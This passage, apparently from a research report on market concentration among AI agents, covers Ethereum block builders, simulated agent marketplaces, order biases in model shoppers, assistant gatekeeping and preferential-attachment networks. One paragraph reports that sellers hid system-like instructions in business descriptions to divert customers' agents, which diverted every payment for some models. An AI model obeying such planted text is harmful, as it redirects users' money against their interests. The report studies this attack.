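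These are shares of blocks, which can differ greatly from shares of profit. Titan and Beaverbuild lost money on a significant proportion of their blocks because they bid more than they received in recorded payments. They may have accepted losses to keep their market share, or searchers may have reimbursed them outside the blockchain.

To measure exclusivity, Zhang and colleagues examined every Ethereum transaction from September 2023 to August 2025. They grouped the token swaps into 164,249 order flows by the program each one called. A builder with half the market will receive about half of an ordinary flow anyway, so they compared each flow's distribution among builders with the builders' market shares that week. They gave more weight to flows that paid more. By this measure, 75 flows were exclusive, and these brought in 71% of builders' trading revenue.

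This measure can never give a very high weekly score to a flow that goes only to a dominant builder, because such a flow looks much like the market as a whole. A flow that goes entirely to a builder with 5% of the market scores over four times as high as a flow of the same value that goes entirely to a builder with 50%. Exclusive orders could therefore be more important to the leading builders than the scores indicate.

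Exclusive orders seem to have helped the leaders get ahead. While Titan and Beaverbuild were gaining control of the market, their shares rose and fell closely with their income from exclusive orders. Searchers prefer a builder that wins often because their orders are then more likely to get into a block, and a builder needs their orders to win. An advantage like this grows by itself and can make a single agent dominant.

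But exclusive orders alone didn't make a builder dominant. One small builder, called "I can haz block?", received 97.4% of an order flow that paid 5,715 ether (Ethereum's currency) over the two years, yet it never reached 10% of the market. Once Titan and Beaverbuild were established, their market shares stopped tracking their income from exclusive orders. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exclusive orders sped up the concentration but that its root cause is the design of the market, where larger builders have lasting advantages, some builders know more than others, and entry is difficult.

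Skill is harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues argue that alliances with leading searchers have replaced technical innovation as the main route to success since the market's early days. Their data record who received which orders, but don't include a separate measure of the quality of each builder's software. Searchers have an incentive to send their orders to the most capable builder, so a builder that was winning through skill would also end up with exclusive orders.

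## Search services and personal assistants as gateways

The middlemen in the previous section passed goods or orders along. Search services and personal assistants act earlier, by determining which sellers a buyer finds out about. An agent's exposure is the number of possible partners it sees before it chooses. Low exposure can keep most buyers and sellers from finding each other, even if any agent may trade with any other.

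### A simulated market with one search service

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft Research. Some agents act for customers and others for businesses, which are Mexican restaurants or contractors, depending on the run.

A customer might ask for a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent writes a search query and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions. It messages some of them to ask about prices and amenities. Their agents reply and send proposals, each with a list of items and a price, and the customer's agent pays for the one it prefers. Businesses can't search for customers, so they can sell only to customers whose agents find them.

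A purchase counts as a success only if it meets all the customer's requirements. The customer then gains twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. A $9 plate at a restaurant without the required live music leaves the customer $9 worse off. Welfare is the total of these gains and losses across all customers.

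The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba that are now more than a year old.

The experiments compared two kinds of search. "Perfect" search gave each customer's agent the three businesses that best matched the request. With it, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. In the realistic version, agents wrote their own queries and got ten businesses per page, chosen by matching words to menu items. Welfare was lower, although the commercial models still did better than picking a business with the right menu at random, or picking the cheapest one without checking amenities. The best agents could therefore handle the conversations and payments well, but much of the value was lost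 at the search stage.

Longer lists of search results made this worse. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 cut welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, some of whose offers arrive early and are accepted.

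This gives a search service a lot of power. Customers do better with a few well-chosen results, but the shorter the list, the more the service controls who gets to sell. This report later describes how exposure affects concentration in a simulated freight market.

### The advantage of answering first

The order of the search results hardly affected which businesses the frontier models chose. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, these models chose each about equally often. But every model strongly favored the proposal that arrived first, choosing it 60–100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it.

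Bansal and colleagues say that speed had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%).

It is less certain that the agents favored speed over quality. If the competing offers were equally good, as in the test of list order, taking the first one left the customer no worse off. To compare speed with quality, researchers would need to make the later offers cheaper until the agents switched. An agent that pays before the other offers arrive would never switch, whatever the discount. But under perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved higher welfare than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that always paid the first business to answer would struggle to do that, so these two models probably compared prices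 at least some of the time.

An advantage for the first proposal concentrates sales only if some sellers are consistently faster than others. Suppose three contractors make equal offers to every customer, and GPT-4.1 chooses among them. If they take turns being fastest, each gets a third of the sales, and the HHI is 3,333. If the same contractor is always fastest, it gets 60% of the sales, and the HHI rises to about 4,490.

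Speed also helps a contractor only with customers who contact it. If there are 300 contractors and each customer contacts three at random, even the fastest contractor hears from only 1% of customers, so it can't win more than 1% of sales. But if the search service shows that contractor to everyone, it can keep about 60% of sales even as the economy grows and more rivals join. It could then spend some of its income on staying fast and paying for placement.

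The Magentic Marketplace experiments are evidence of a bias that could produce a dominant seller, but no seller could become dominant in the experiments themselves. Businesses didn't carry earnings from one round of trading to the next. Bansal and colleagues also built each business around one customer's order, so it probably couldn't satisfy anyone else. They measured customers' welfare and agents' choices, not sellers' market shares.

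Sellers could also win sales by attacking customers' agents. Some businesses' descriptions contained text that looked like system instructions and told agents to choose that business or avoid its competitors. With GPT-4o and two small open models, this often diverted every payment to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted it.

### Order effects in other models

More recent tests suggest that list order matters mainly for weak models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models make 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, showing each choice twice with the order changed. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time, so anyone who controlled the order of the list would control nearly all their bookings. The other 23 chose mostly based on the hotels themselves, and the more capable ones had stronger and more consistent preferences about price and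 quality.

These preferences could also concentrate sales. Eleven of the 23 models preferred each of the study's five big hotel chains to an otherwise identical independent hotel. That number fell to seven once Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood. If most travellers used the same one of these models, the chains would get extra bookings across most of the market.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two products that differed only in price and measured how much more the first-listed one could cost before the models chose it less than half the time. This premium was at most 3.2% for price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and over 80% for two small models that barely reacted to price. A platform that sells first place therefore has little to offer sellers if its users have price-sensitive agents.

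Both studies showed the models all the options at once, so neither tested whether newer models still take the first offer to arrive. The results do suggest that the market could counter this tendency by holding proposals back and releasing them together, since frontier models might then treat them like a list and compare them.

### A few gatekeepers or tireless shoppers

Companies that supply real assistants have commercial interests, unlike the search service in Magentic Marketplace, and people disagree about how those interests will affect buyers and sellers.

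Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears that one or a few companies will come to stand between people and nearly everything they buy. The article presents *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report by the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies. All the major AI companies have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, and several can promote them through products that people already use. If users find it hard to leave, sellers will have to reach them through these agents. The companies could then charge high commissions and favour sellers who pay for priority. Colville accepts that the danger is much smaller if users can easily switch.

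The market for assistants is already concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had over 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. Even if the three had equal shares, this implies an HHI of at least 2,350. But in France, agents account for less than 5% of visits to online shops, though the authority thinks this could approach 25% by 2030.

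Patrick Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, is more hopeful. In a note quoted in *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026), he points out that companies often profit because customers are inattentive or badly informed. For example, travel sites sell overpriced insurance at the end of a booking, and people who forget to cancel subscriptions subsidise those who remember. He asks how markets would look if everyone spent at least ten hours researching each purchase. Personal agents could come close to that, which would reward companies for making better products and weaken those that rely on being the first thing a customer sees.

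Collison acknowledges assuming that agents will be on the consumer's side, but suspects this will be the winning strategy for the companies that supply them. Collison is also unsure whether sales will become more or less concentrated. Well-informed agents might all settle on the same product, or they might match people with different tastes to many different ones. Cowen adds that sellers' agents may collude, perhaps without the sellers intending it, and that some prices could rise for a while and then suddenly drop.

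The results of Magentic Marketplace fit poorly with Collison's forecast. Most of its agents contacted few businesses, did worse with more choice and accepted the first offer, much like the inattentive shoppers they would replace. Kireyev's results are more encouraging, because the more capable agents chose most consistently on price and quality. If this continues, how well an agent searches will probably matter less than on whose behalf it searches. In the Open Markets Institute report *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when they don't.

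The two sides disagree mainly over how easily people can change assistants. An assistant can act as a critical trader only for buyers sellers can't reach any other way. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that people often use several agents in parallel, which gives sellers more than one route to them. But an agent that remembers years of purchases and preferences is more useful than a new one, and users can't easily take that history with them.

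### Closed and open networks

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what agents can say to each other from whom they are allowed to contact. Language models make communication "unscripted", so a customer's agent can ask a caterer's agent about an unusual menu even if neither company has written a form for it. Communication is "unrestricted" only if any agent may contact any other, which depends on the companies that control access.

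In a closed network, which Rothschild and colleagues call an agentic walled garden, one company decides which agents may take part. Meta took a step in this direction in March 2025 by giving businesses on Facebook and Instagram free agents that only users of its platforms could reach. The operator of a closed network can keep out fraudulent sellers, collect ratings and insure customers against agents' mistakes. It can also take a large cut, as app stores do.

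In an open "web of agents", people and businesses own their agents, and any two agents can trade. Assistants act like web browsers, and business agents act like websites. Rothschild and colleagues expect that middlemen would still provide recommendations, insurance and help with disputes, but that easy switching between them would force them to compete and would limit their profits.

Controlling search remains an advantage even when agents operate in an open system. Rothschild and colleagues think paid ranking is very likely in a walled garden, and also in an open web where a few search services dominate. Magentic Marketplace was open in their sense, since any customer's agent could contact any business, but customers depended on one search service to find businesses.

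Assistants may themselves need another company's permission to reach users. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that Meta shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp's interface for businesses in January 2026, leaving its own assistant as the only one there. In June, the European Commission ordered Meta to let them back in while it investigated. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* explains that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires companies that control important operating systems to let users uninstall a pre-installed agent unless it is essential, and to give outside agents the same access to the device as the companies' own agents. These rules make it easier to choose a different assistant but don't determine how that assistant ranks sellers.

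### An open index of agents

Project NANDA, led by Ramesh Raskar at the MIT Media Lab, aims to make agents easy to find without putting one company in charge. Raskar compares today's AI to the mainframe era and expects a shift like the one to personal computers, after which everyone will have their own agents. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, from July 2026, describes the project's aim as keeping the network open before corporate consolidation makes that impossible.

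The project's design, set out in *Beyond DNS* (2025), resembles the domain name system, which turns a website's name into the address of the computer that hosts it. Looking up an agent's identifier in the NANDA index returns a signed record of at most 120 bytes. The record points to a longer description, called AgentFacts, of the agent's abilities and where to reach it. Cryptographic signatures let other agents check the agent's identity and who vouches for its abilities. Because the index stores so little, an agent can change its description without changing its entry.

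*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes the index as a "quilt" of registries that companies, governments and individuals can run themselves, so there doesn't have to be one master list. An agent can have its own entry in the index or stay in an outside registry that the index points to. An agent in a closed network could therefore be visible outside it if the network's owner agreed.

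An index like this makes it harder for a company to control access by controlling identities and addresses. But deciding which of 10,000 genuine translation agents to show a customer first still requires ranking, and a dominant search service could be built on an open index, just as Google is built on the open domain name system.

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) attributes the failure of the Semantic Web, an earlier plan to make web content readable by software, to the lack of any revenue for maintaining its shared vocabularies. Open agent networks could fail for the same reason unless the agents and the people who maintain the infrastructure get paid.

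Established companies built the payment systems that now exist for agents. OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and sellers have to apply to join its programme. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, from January 2026, seems more open because sellers can post a file on their own websites describing what their systems can do. PPC Land reports that a scan of over 3 million websites in May 2026 found only 26 that used it.

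### Evidence that would separate the forecasts

Colville and Collison could both be right, because Colville is worried about the companies that supply assistants, while Collison is talking about companies that sell to inattentive customers. Suppose an airline sells travel insurance for $30 that costs $10 elsewhere. An assistant that finds the cheaper policy saves its user $20. But if the company that supplies the assistant recommends only insurers that pay it a $15 commission, the price of the cheaper policy might rise to $25. The airline loses its easy profit either way, but in the second case the user saves only $5.

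A fall in sales of overpriced insurance would therefore fit both forecasts. To distinguish them, researchers would need to track the full price buyers pay and the fees sellers pay to assistants. If Collison is right, agent users should pay less for the same quality, and fees should stay low. If fees rose enough to use up most of the savings, that would support Colville, especially if users stayed with their assistants anyway.

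Experiments could test whether assistants act in the buyer's interest by adapting Buecheler and colleagues' method, with paid placement or a commission in place of list order. Researchers could give an assistant two equivalent products, only one of which earns the assistant's supplier a payment, and raise that product's price until the assistant stops recommending it. A premium of 1% would harm users little, but one of 20% would mean that the supplier could steer their purchases to whichever seller paid it most.

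Collison's question about superstar products needs a different test, in which many assistants shop for people with different tastes. The French authority ran a loosely similar test in May 2026, putting 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. PPC Land reports that the ten most visited websites received 24% of the two agents' visits. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the questions about what to buy, while Gemini's most frequent source for these was YouTube, at 19.4%. These results are some evidence against everyone converging on the same products, but the authority warns that they aren't statistically significant, and an agent might not buy anything from the websites it reads.

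Real purchases would be better evidence, but there are still few of them to study. When Walmart let shoppers buy inside ChatGPT, those shoppers reportedly completed purchases about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's site.

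## Growing networks in which links attract links

Some newcomers to a market choose partners by copying agents that are already there instead of using a search service, so they mostly end up with partners that are already popular. This pattern, called preferential attachment, favours early agents. Whether it makes any of them dominant depends on how strongly links attract more links and on how much agents differ in quality.

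### The basic model

The standard model comes from Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). It starts with a few agents. At each step, one new agent joins the market and makes m links to existing agents. Agents and links are never removed. The chance that the new agent picks a given agent is that agent's degree divided by the sum of all degrees, so an agent with ten links is ten times as likely to get the next one as an agent with one link.

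After t steps there are about mt links and therefore 2mt link ends. An agent with k links gets any particular new link with probability k/2mt. The newcomer makes m links, so the agent gains k/2t links per step on average. For an agent that joined at step s with m links, this growth rate gives

k = m√(t/s).

An agent's degree therefore grows as the square root of the market's size, and the market has to quadruple for the degree to double.

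The same formula gives the expected number of hubs. At step t, an agent has more than k links if it joined before step m²t/k². One agent joins per step, so the fraction of agents with more than k links is about m²/k², and the fraction with exactly k links is about 2m²/k³. Doubling k therefore divides the fraction with exactly k links by eight. A distribution that falls by a constant factor each time k doubles is a power law, and a network whose link counts follow a power law is scale-free.

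*Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, gives the exact fraction of agents with k links as 2m(m + 1)/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)], where m is the number of links each newcomer forms. With one link per newcomer, two thirds of the agents have only that link, and 1.8% have ten or more. In a market of 10,000 agents, about two have 100 or more. If newcomers instead chose partners completely at random, the best-connected of the 10,000 would have only about 13 links.

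The hubs also depend on growth. When Barabási and Albert kept the number of agents fixed and only added links, every agent was eventually linked to every other.

### Hubs with a shrinking share

If each newcomer adds one link, the first agent in a market of 10,000 agents has about √10,000 = 100 links. Each link has two ends, so the first agent has 100 of the market's 20,000 link ends, or 0.5%. In a market of a million, it has about 1,000 of 2 million, or 0.05%. No agent can have more than about 50%, because the other end of each of its links belongs to another agent. The richest sellers in Kakade and colleagues' market, which also grew by preferential attachment, faced a similar square-root limit on their income.

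Galashin (2013) proves in *Existence of a persistent hub in the convex preferential attachment model* that one agent eventually gains the most links and keeps its lead forever. A newcomer with one link has a 1 in 512 chance of ever catching up with an agent that has ten, and each further link the leader gains halves that chance. All agents in this model are identical, so the permanent leader owes its position to an early start and some luck.

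Attraction in proportion to degree therefore produces hubs, and even a lasting leader, but no dominant agent.

How quickly the leader's share shrinks depends on how newcomers find partners. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) points out that newcomers can tend to link to well-connected agents without knowing anyone's degree, just by looking one step beyond an agent picked at random. If a newcomer asks a random agent which partner it chose when it joined, an agent that 50 others chose is 50 times as likely to be named as an agent that only one chose.

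In one model that Albert and Barabási describe, newcomers follow such a referral with probability r and otherwise link to the random agent itself. When r is 1/2, this is equivalent to the basic model with one link per newcomer. For higher r, the leader's degree grows roughly as the market's size to the power r. Setting r to 0.9 gives almost the same power law that Barabási and Albert found for links to web pages. The leader's share then falls by only 37% when the market grows a hundredfold, compared with 90% in the basic model. An agent could therefore keep a large share for a very long time without being dominant in the strict sense.

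### Attraction that rises faster than degree

Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000), made the chance of gaining a new link proportional to the number of existing links raised to a power γ. The basic model has γ = 1. With γ = 2, an agent with ten links is 100 times as likely to gain the next link as an agent with one.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that a single agent already has a link to each of N others, who have no links among themselves. The leader's attraction is N^γ. The others have one link each, so their attractions add up to N. The next newcomer chooses the leader with probability

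N^γ / (N^γ + N).

Suppose each new agent links to one existing agent, chosen with probability proportional to its number of links raised to the power γ. If a leader is already linked to every other agent, its chance of getting the next link at γ = 1 is one half, whatever the size of the market, so it can't hold that position. At γ = 1.5, the chance is 99% in a market of 10,000 agents and approaches 100% as the market grows. Krapivsky and colleagues show that for any γ above 1, one agent ends up linked to nearly all the others. Above 2, the first agent has some chance of getting every link, about 27% at γ = 3.

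Just above the threshold, the takeover is much less complete at realistic sizes. With γ = 1.1, about 28% of newcomers to a market of 10,000 would choose someone else even if the leader started with every link.

Researchers can measure γ in a network if they know when each member joined. They record each member's degree at one moment and then count how many new links members of each degree gain over a short period. Albert and Barabási report values of about 1 for scientific citations, the Internet and some networks of co-authors, and about 0.8 for film actors and for co-authors in neuroscience. None of these values was clearly above 1. No paper came close to dominating the citation data that Krapivsky and colleagues used, since the most cited of 783,339 papers had 0.13% of all citations.

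In markets of agents, γ could be above 1 because agents can gain more from making the same choice as others than scientists do. Searchers on Ethereum had good reason to choose the same builder as other searchers, whereas a scientist gains little from citing the same paper as everyone else. The study of Ethereum builders didn't measure γ, however.

### Agents of unequal quality

In the basic model, an agent that arrives late has little chance of overtaking earlier ones, even if it is better. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, gave each agent a fixed quality called fitness, which is drawn at random when the agent joins. An agent's chance of receiving a new link is proportional to its fitness times its degree. They identified three regimes, depending on how common very fit agents are.

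If everyone is equally fit, this is just the basic model, and the first movers lead.

If fitness varies and very fit agents are fairly common, fitter agents gain links faster and can overtake older ones. An agent's degree still grows as a power of t/s, but the exponent is now proportional to its fitness. For example, when fitness is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the exponent is fitness divided by 1.255. Suppose an agent with a fitness of 0.5 joins first, and one with a fitness close to 1 joins 100th. The latecomer catches up when the market reaches 10,000 agents and both have about 39 links. At a million agents, the latecomer has about 1,540 links and the older agent has about 250.

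The leader's share still shrinks in this regime, because even the fittest agent's power is only about 0.8. *Competing growth processes with random growth rates and random birth times* (Mailler, Mörters and Senkevich, 2019) proves that the largest degree grows more slowly than the market for a wide range of fitness distributions.

Bianconi and Barabási predicted that if very fit agents are rare enough, the fittest agent will keep a fixed share of the links however large the market becomes. They called this winner-takes-all outcome condensation, because the equations match those for a gas whose particles collect in the lowest energy state. They suggested Microsoft's lasting hold on operating systems as a possible example, though that is a market share and not a count of links.

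Condensation happens because most agents can't attract enough links. Each newcomer adds one link, so agents have to receive one link each on average. If the highest possible fitness is 1, agents with fitness x receive at most x/(1 − x) links on average, which is 1 for a fitness of 0.5, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. Any more would require the fittest agents to gain links faster than the market adds them. If the average of x/(1 − x) across all agents is at least 1, together they can absorb every new link. If it is less than 1, the remaining links pile up on the few agents with fitness closest to 1.

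When fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one agent in ten has a fitness above 0.9. The average is infinite, so no links are left over. If the density of agents at fitness x is instead proportional to (1 − x)², only one agent in 1,000 has a fitness above 0.9. The average is then one half, so half of all new links go to agents with fitness near 1. Condensation occurs for any density proportional to (1 − x) raised to a power above 1. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *First to Market is not Everything* that this test of the average is correct.

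Borgs and colleagues also showed that condensation can't happen if there are only a few possible levels of fitness. Many agents then share the top level and divide the links among themselves. There would be only a few levels if an agent's fitness depended only on which of a few AI models it used.

### Does one agent get the surplus?

Bianconi and Barabási correctly predicted condensation, but they were wrong that a single agent would win. Dereich, Mailler and Mörters (2016) prove in *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes* that the largest agent's share of the links tends to zero for a broad class of distributions with a maximum fitness, including the (1 − x)² example. Slightly fitter newcomers keep overtaking the old leaders, and a growing group of agents together holds the surplus links.

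Bianconi and Barabási had seen the leader keep a constant share in simulations of up to 100,000 agents, probably because leaders change so slowly. In the (1 − x)² example, the leader in a market of n agents typically joined at a position on the order of (ln n)³, which is about 1,500th in a market of 100,000 and only about 2,600th in a market of a million. *Dynamics of condensation in growing complex networks* also presents evidence that one agent, not necessarily the fittest, stays ahead for very long times. The theorem may therefore offer little help to competitors, because a real market could disappear before its leader does.

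A single winner can still emerge if newcomers choose partners differently. In *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitness* (2018), each newcomer draws several candidates, with popular agents more likely to be drawn, and links to the fittest of them. One agent then captures a positive share of all links.

With three candidates, the fittest agent's share of all link ends should settle at about 38% and stay there until a fitter agent overtakes it. If its share is s, the chance that it is among the candidates is 1 − (1 − s)³, and it wins whenever it is a candidate. Each step adds two link ends, so its share settles where s equals half that chance.

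This result is worrying for markets with search services. A service that shortlists popular sellers and an assistant that picks the best seller from the shortlist may each seem reasonable, but together they could make sales far more concentrated than they would be if buyers weighed popularity and quality at the same time.

The structure of a finished network may not show why one agent gained the most links. *Condensation phase transition in nonlinear fitness networks* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2011) combined fitness with a variable γ in simulations of 1,000 steps. The fittest agent tended to collect the most links when fitness mattered most, but the first agent could do so regardless of its fitness when γ was high. A standard measure of clustering approached the same value in both cases. Determining whether an agent won through quality or an early start therefore requires a record of how the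 network grew or, better, several runs of the same market.

### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times with real people. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

Some participants saw only the songs. Their downloads gave a measure of each song's quality, or at least its appeal to people who didn't know what others had chosen. The researchers split the rest at random into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. Every world had the same songs and the same type of audience, so if a song was a hit in one and a failure in another, the reason had to be chance and the history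 of earlier downloads.

The experiment had two versions. The first showed the songs in a grid in no particular order. The second showed them in a list with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

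Preferential attachment can produce this kind of unpredictability even without differences in quality. Suppose two agents start with one link each and attract new links in proportion to the number they already have. The first agent's eventual share of their combined links is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. In Music Lab, quality seems to have ruled out only the most extreme upsets.

Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants in total, they reversed the songs' popularity rankings, so that the least popular appeared the most popular, and showed the result to new participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. A seller with a mediocre agent might therefore gain a lot from fake early customers, though an outstanding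 competitor would probably survive them.

Music Lab measured downloads of a fixed set of songs, so its results don't show whether a leader would keep its share as new competitors arrived. Its participants were also human, and language models may respond to popularity differently, as a later section discusses.

### Are power laws common?

Much of the original case for preferential attachment was that real networks seemed to follow power laws. Barabási and Albert's examples included networks of 325,729 web pages and 212,250 film actors. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) applied stricter statistical tests to nearly 1,000 networks and found strong evidence of a power law in only a few. A log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail of large values, fitted most of the networks as well as or better than a power law.

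Voitalov and colleagues replied in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) that real data are never perfectly clean. They counted a network as scale-free if its largest degrees approximately followed a power law, and found that such networks were not so rare.

The shape of the degree distribution is weak evidence of how a network grew. Krapivsky and colleagues noted that only γ = 1 gives a true power law, but the distributions predicted for γ between about 0.8 and 1 are hard to tell apart for degrees up to 1,000.

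The dispute also matters less for dominance than for network science. If the degree distribution has a finite average and stays the same as the market grows, the leader's share normally shrinks towards zero, whether the distribution is log-normal or a power law. Measuring γ directly or tracking the leader's share over time would be a better test.

### Links that age

Real agents become outdated and lose customers, but in the basic model they keep their links and their appeal forever. Albert and Barabási describe a model in which random links disappear as the market grows. If one link disappears for every four that newcomers add, an agent's number of links grows as the cube root of the market's size instead of the square root. The first of 10,000 agents then has about 22 links instead of 100.

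An agent's attraction can also fade with age. Another model in their review divides it by the agent's age raised to some power. Once that exponent exceeds 1, the power law disappears and very large hubs become extremely rare. *Preferential Attachment Trees with Vertex Death* (Lodewijks, 2025) considers agents that can die. Depending on how birth and death rates vary, the agent with the most links may remain one of the oldest survivors, or much younger agents may keep taking over.

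Ageing is a good reason to doubt that one piece of software will lead forever, but a weaker reason to doubt that one owner will. A company can replace its agent with a new version that keeps the same name, customers and reputation, whereas a film actor can't pass a career on to a younger replacement. Links counted per owner therefore need not age at all.

### Links and income

An agent with many links is not necessarily wealthy. Links predicted income poorly in Kakade and colleagues' market, and wealth can concentrate in one agent while the links stay the same, as a later section explains.

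But the number of links can also understate an agent's power. If each newcomer makes only one link, there is a single route between any two agents, and every agent along it is a critical trader. In the basic model, the first agent's share of links shrinks towards zero as the market grows, but on average it stays on the only route between half of all pairs of other agents. The third agent is equally likely to link to the first or the second, so the first agent is between the other two half the time, and the same odds apply to every later pair.

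If the first agent could charge for passing deals along, it might therefore dominate income in the market even with only a tiny share of the market's links. Newcomers could weaken that position by making a second link, which would give many pairs of agents another route.

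## Language-model agents that choose their own partners

In the growing networks of the previous section, a fixed rule determines which agents a newcomer links to. Language-model agents follow no such rule, so researchers have to test whether these agents prefer partners that already have many links. The results depend heavily on what the agents see when they choose.

### Early tests

In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023), agents running on GPT-3.5 joined a simulated social network one at a time. Each newcomer saw a randomly ordered list of all existing members, showing their three-character names and numbers of friends, and then chose whom to link to.

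In simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, nearly all the links went to a handful of agents. The network should have been random when agents couldn't see how many friends the others had, but some still collected far more links because GPT-3.5 was biased toward certain combinations of letters in their names. A name therefore acted like fitness in a network model, and a newcomer with the right name could overtake older agents. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the names before every choice.

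| | Number of friends shown | Number of friends hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names kept | A few hubs with nearly all the links | Unequal, but unrelated to age |
| Names shuffled | Hubs of many sizes, older agents ahead | Random network |

With shuffled names and visible numbers, an agent's chance of gaining a link rose roughly in proportion to the number of links it already had, as in Barabási and Albert's model. However, the hubs were larger than the model predicts. The fraction of agents with a given number of links fell by a factor of about four each time that number doubled, whereas the model predicts a factor of eight. Agents' preference for well-connected partners may therefore have been somewhat stronger than proportional.

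*Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) compared several models in networks of 200 agents. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 tended to pick well-connected agents, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick the best-connected one, which produced networks close to a star.

They also tested the models on real networks by removing one of a person's links and asking a model to choose a partner for that person from a short list that included the old one. They estimated how strongly the choice depended on degree, using an exponent roughly comparable to γ in the previous section, where a value above 1 lets one agent take nearly all the links. On three Facebook networks from American colleges, the exponent was between 0.18 and 0.46 for all five models, and similarity between people mattered more. In a company's network, the exponent was above 1 for three of the five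 models, and agents standing in for employees often chose managers. Hubs are therefore more likely if agents treat a market more like a workplace than a circle of friends.

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) collected over a million decisions from four models. Each newcomer saw only 10 or 50 existing agents, drawn at random. When the list showed only each agent's number of links, the models behaved much as if they always picked the agents with the most links, and larger hubs formed with lists of 50 than with lists of 10. Adding a personal attribute such as political orientation made the models favour hubs less, because they also favoured agents similar to the newcomer.

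A random shortlist prevents dominance even if every newcomer picks the most popular agent it sees. In a network of n agents, the leader appears on a list of 50 with probability 50/n, so its chances fall as the network grows. Adding up these chances gives the leader at most about 220 links in a network of 1,500 agents (15% of agents) and about 545 in a network of a million (0.05%). In the study by De Marzo and colleagues, newcomers saw every agent, so this limit did not apply.

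Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that in the tests that showed only link counts, the models may simply have used the one piece of information they had. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of experiments with groups of language models, found that reported effects such as herding often vanish or reverse under stricter controls. One of these controls is to keep the agents from knowing what the experiment is about.

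### Two types of agent

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave each agent only one of the five pieces of text needed to answer a question, so it had to find partners to learn the rest. In one task, the questions are about passages from books. In the other, agents debate everyday questions, such as whether language apps can make someone fluent.

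There are two types of agent, which differ in the model they run on, in the role their instructions give them, or in both. The network starts with two agents of each type and no links. At each step, the software picks one of three events:

- With probability 1/4, a new agent joins and sends proposals to existing agents.
- With probability 1/4, a new agent joins and existing agents send proposals to it.
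- With probability 1/2, no one joins and existing agents send proposals to each other.

Each event involves three proposals. A run has 100 steps, but a new agent joins in only about half of them, so the default settings produce about 54 agents by the end. The abstract's figure of 100 agents seems to be the number of steps.

The sender makes a proposal by writing a paragraph arguing that the receiver should work with it. The receiver sees this pitch, along with the sender's text, role and model name. It can reject the proposal or grant some amount of three resources: tokens (the units of text that models process), extra rounds of conversation, and reasoning effort. Its instructions are to favour the agent it considers more reliable, judging by "the persuasiveness, representativeness, and confidence of its pitch".

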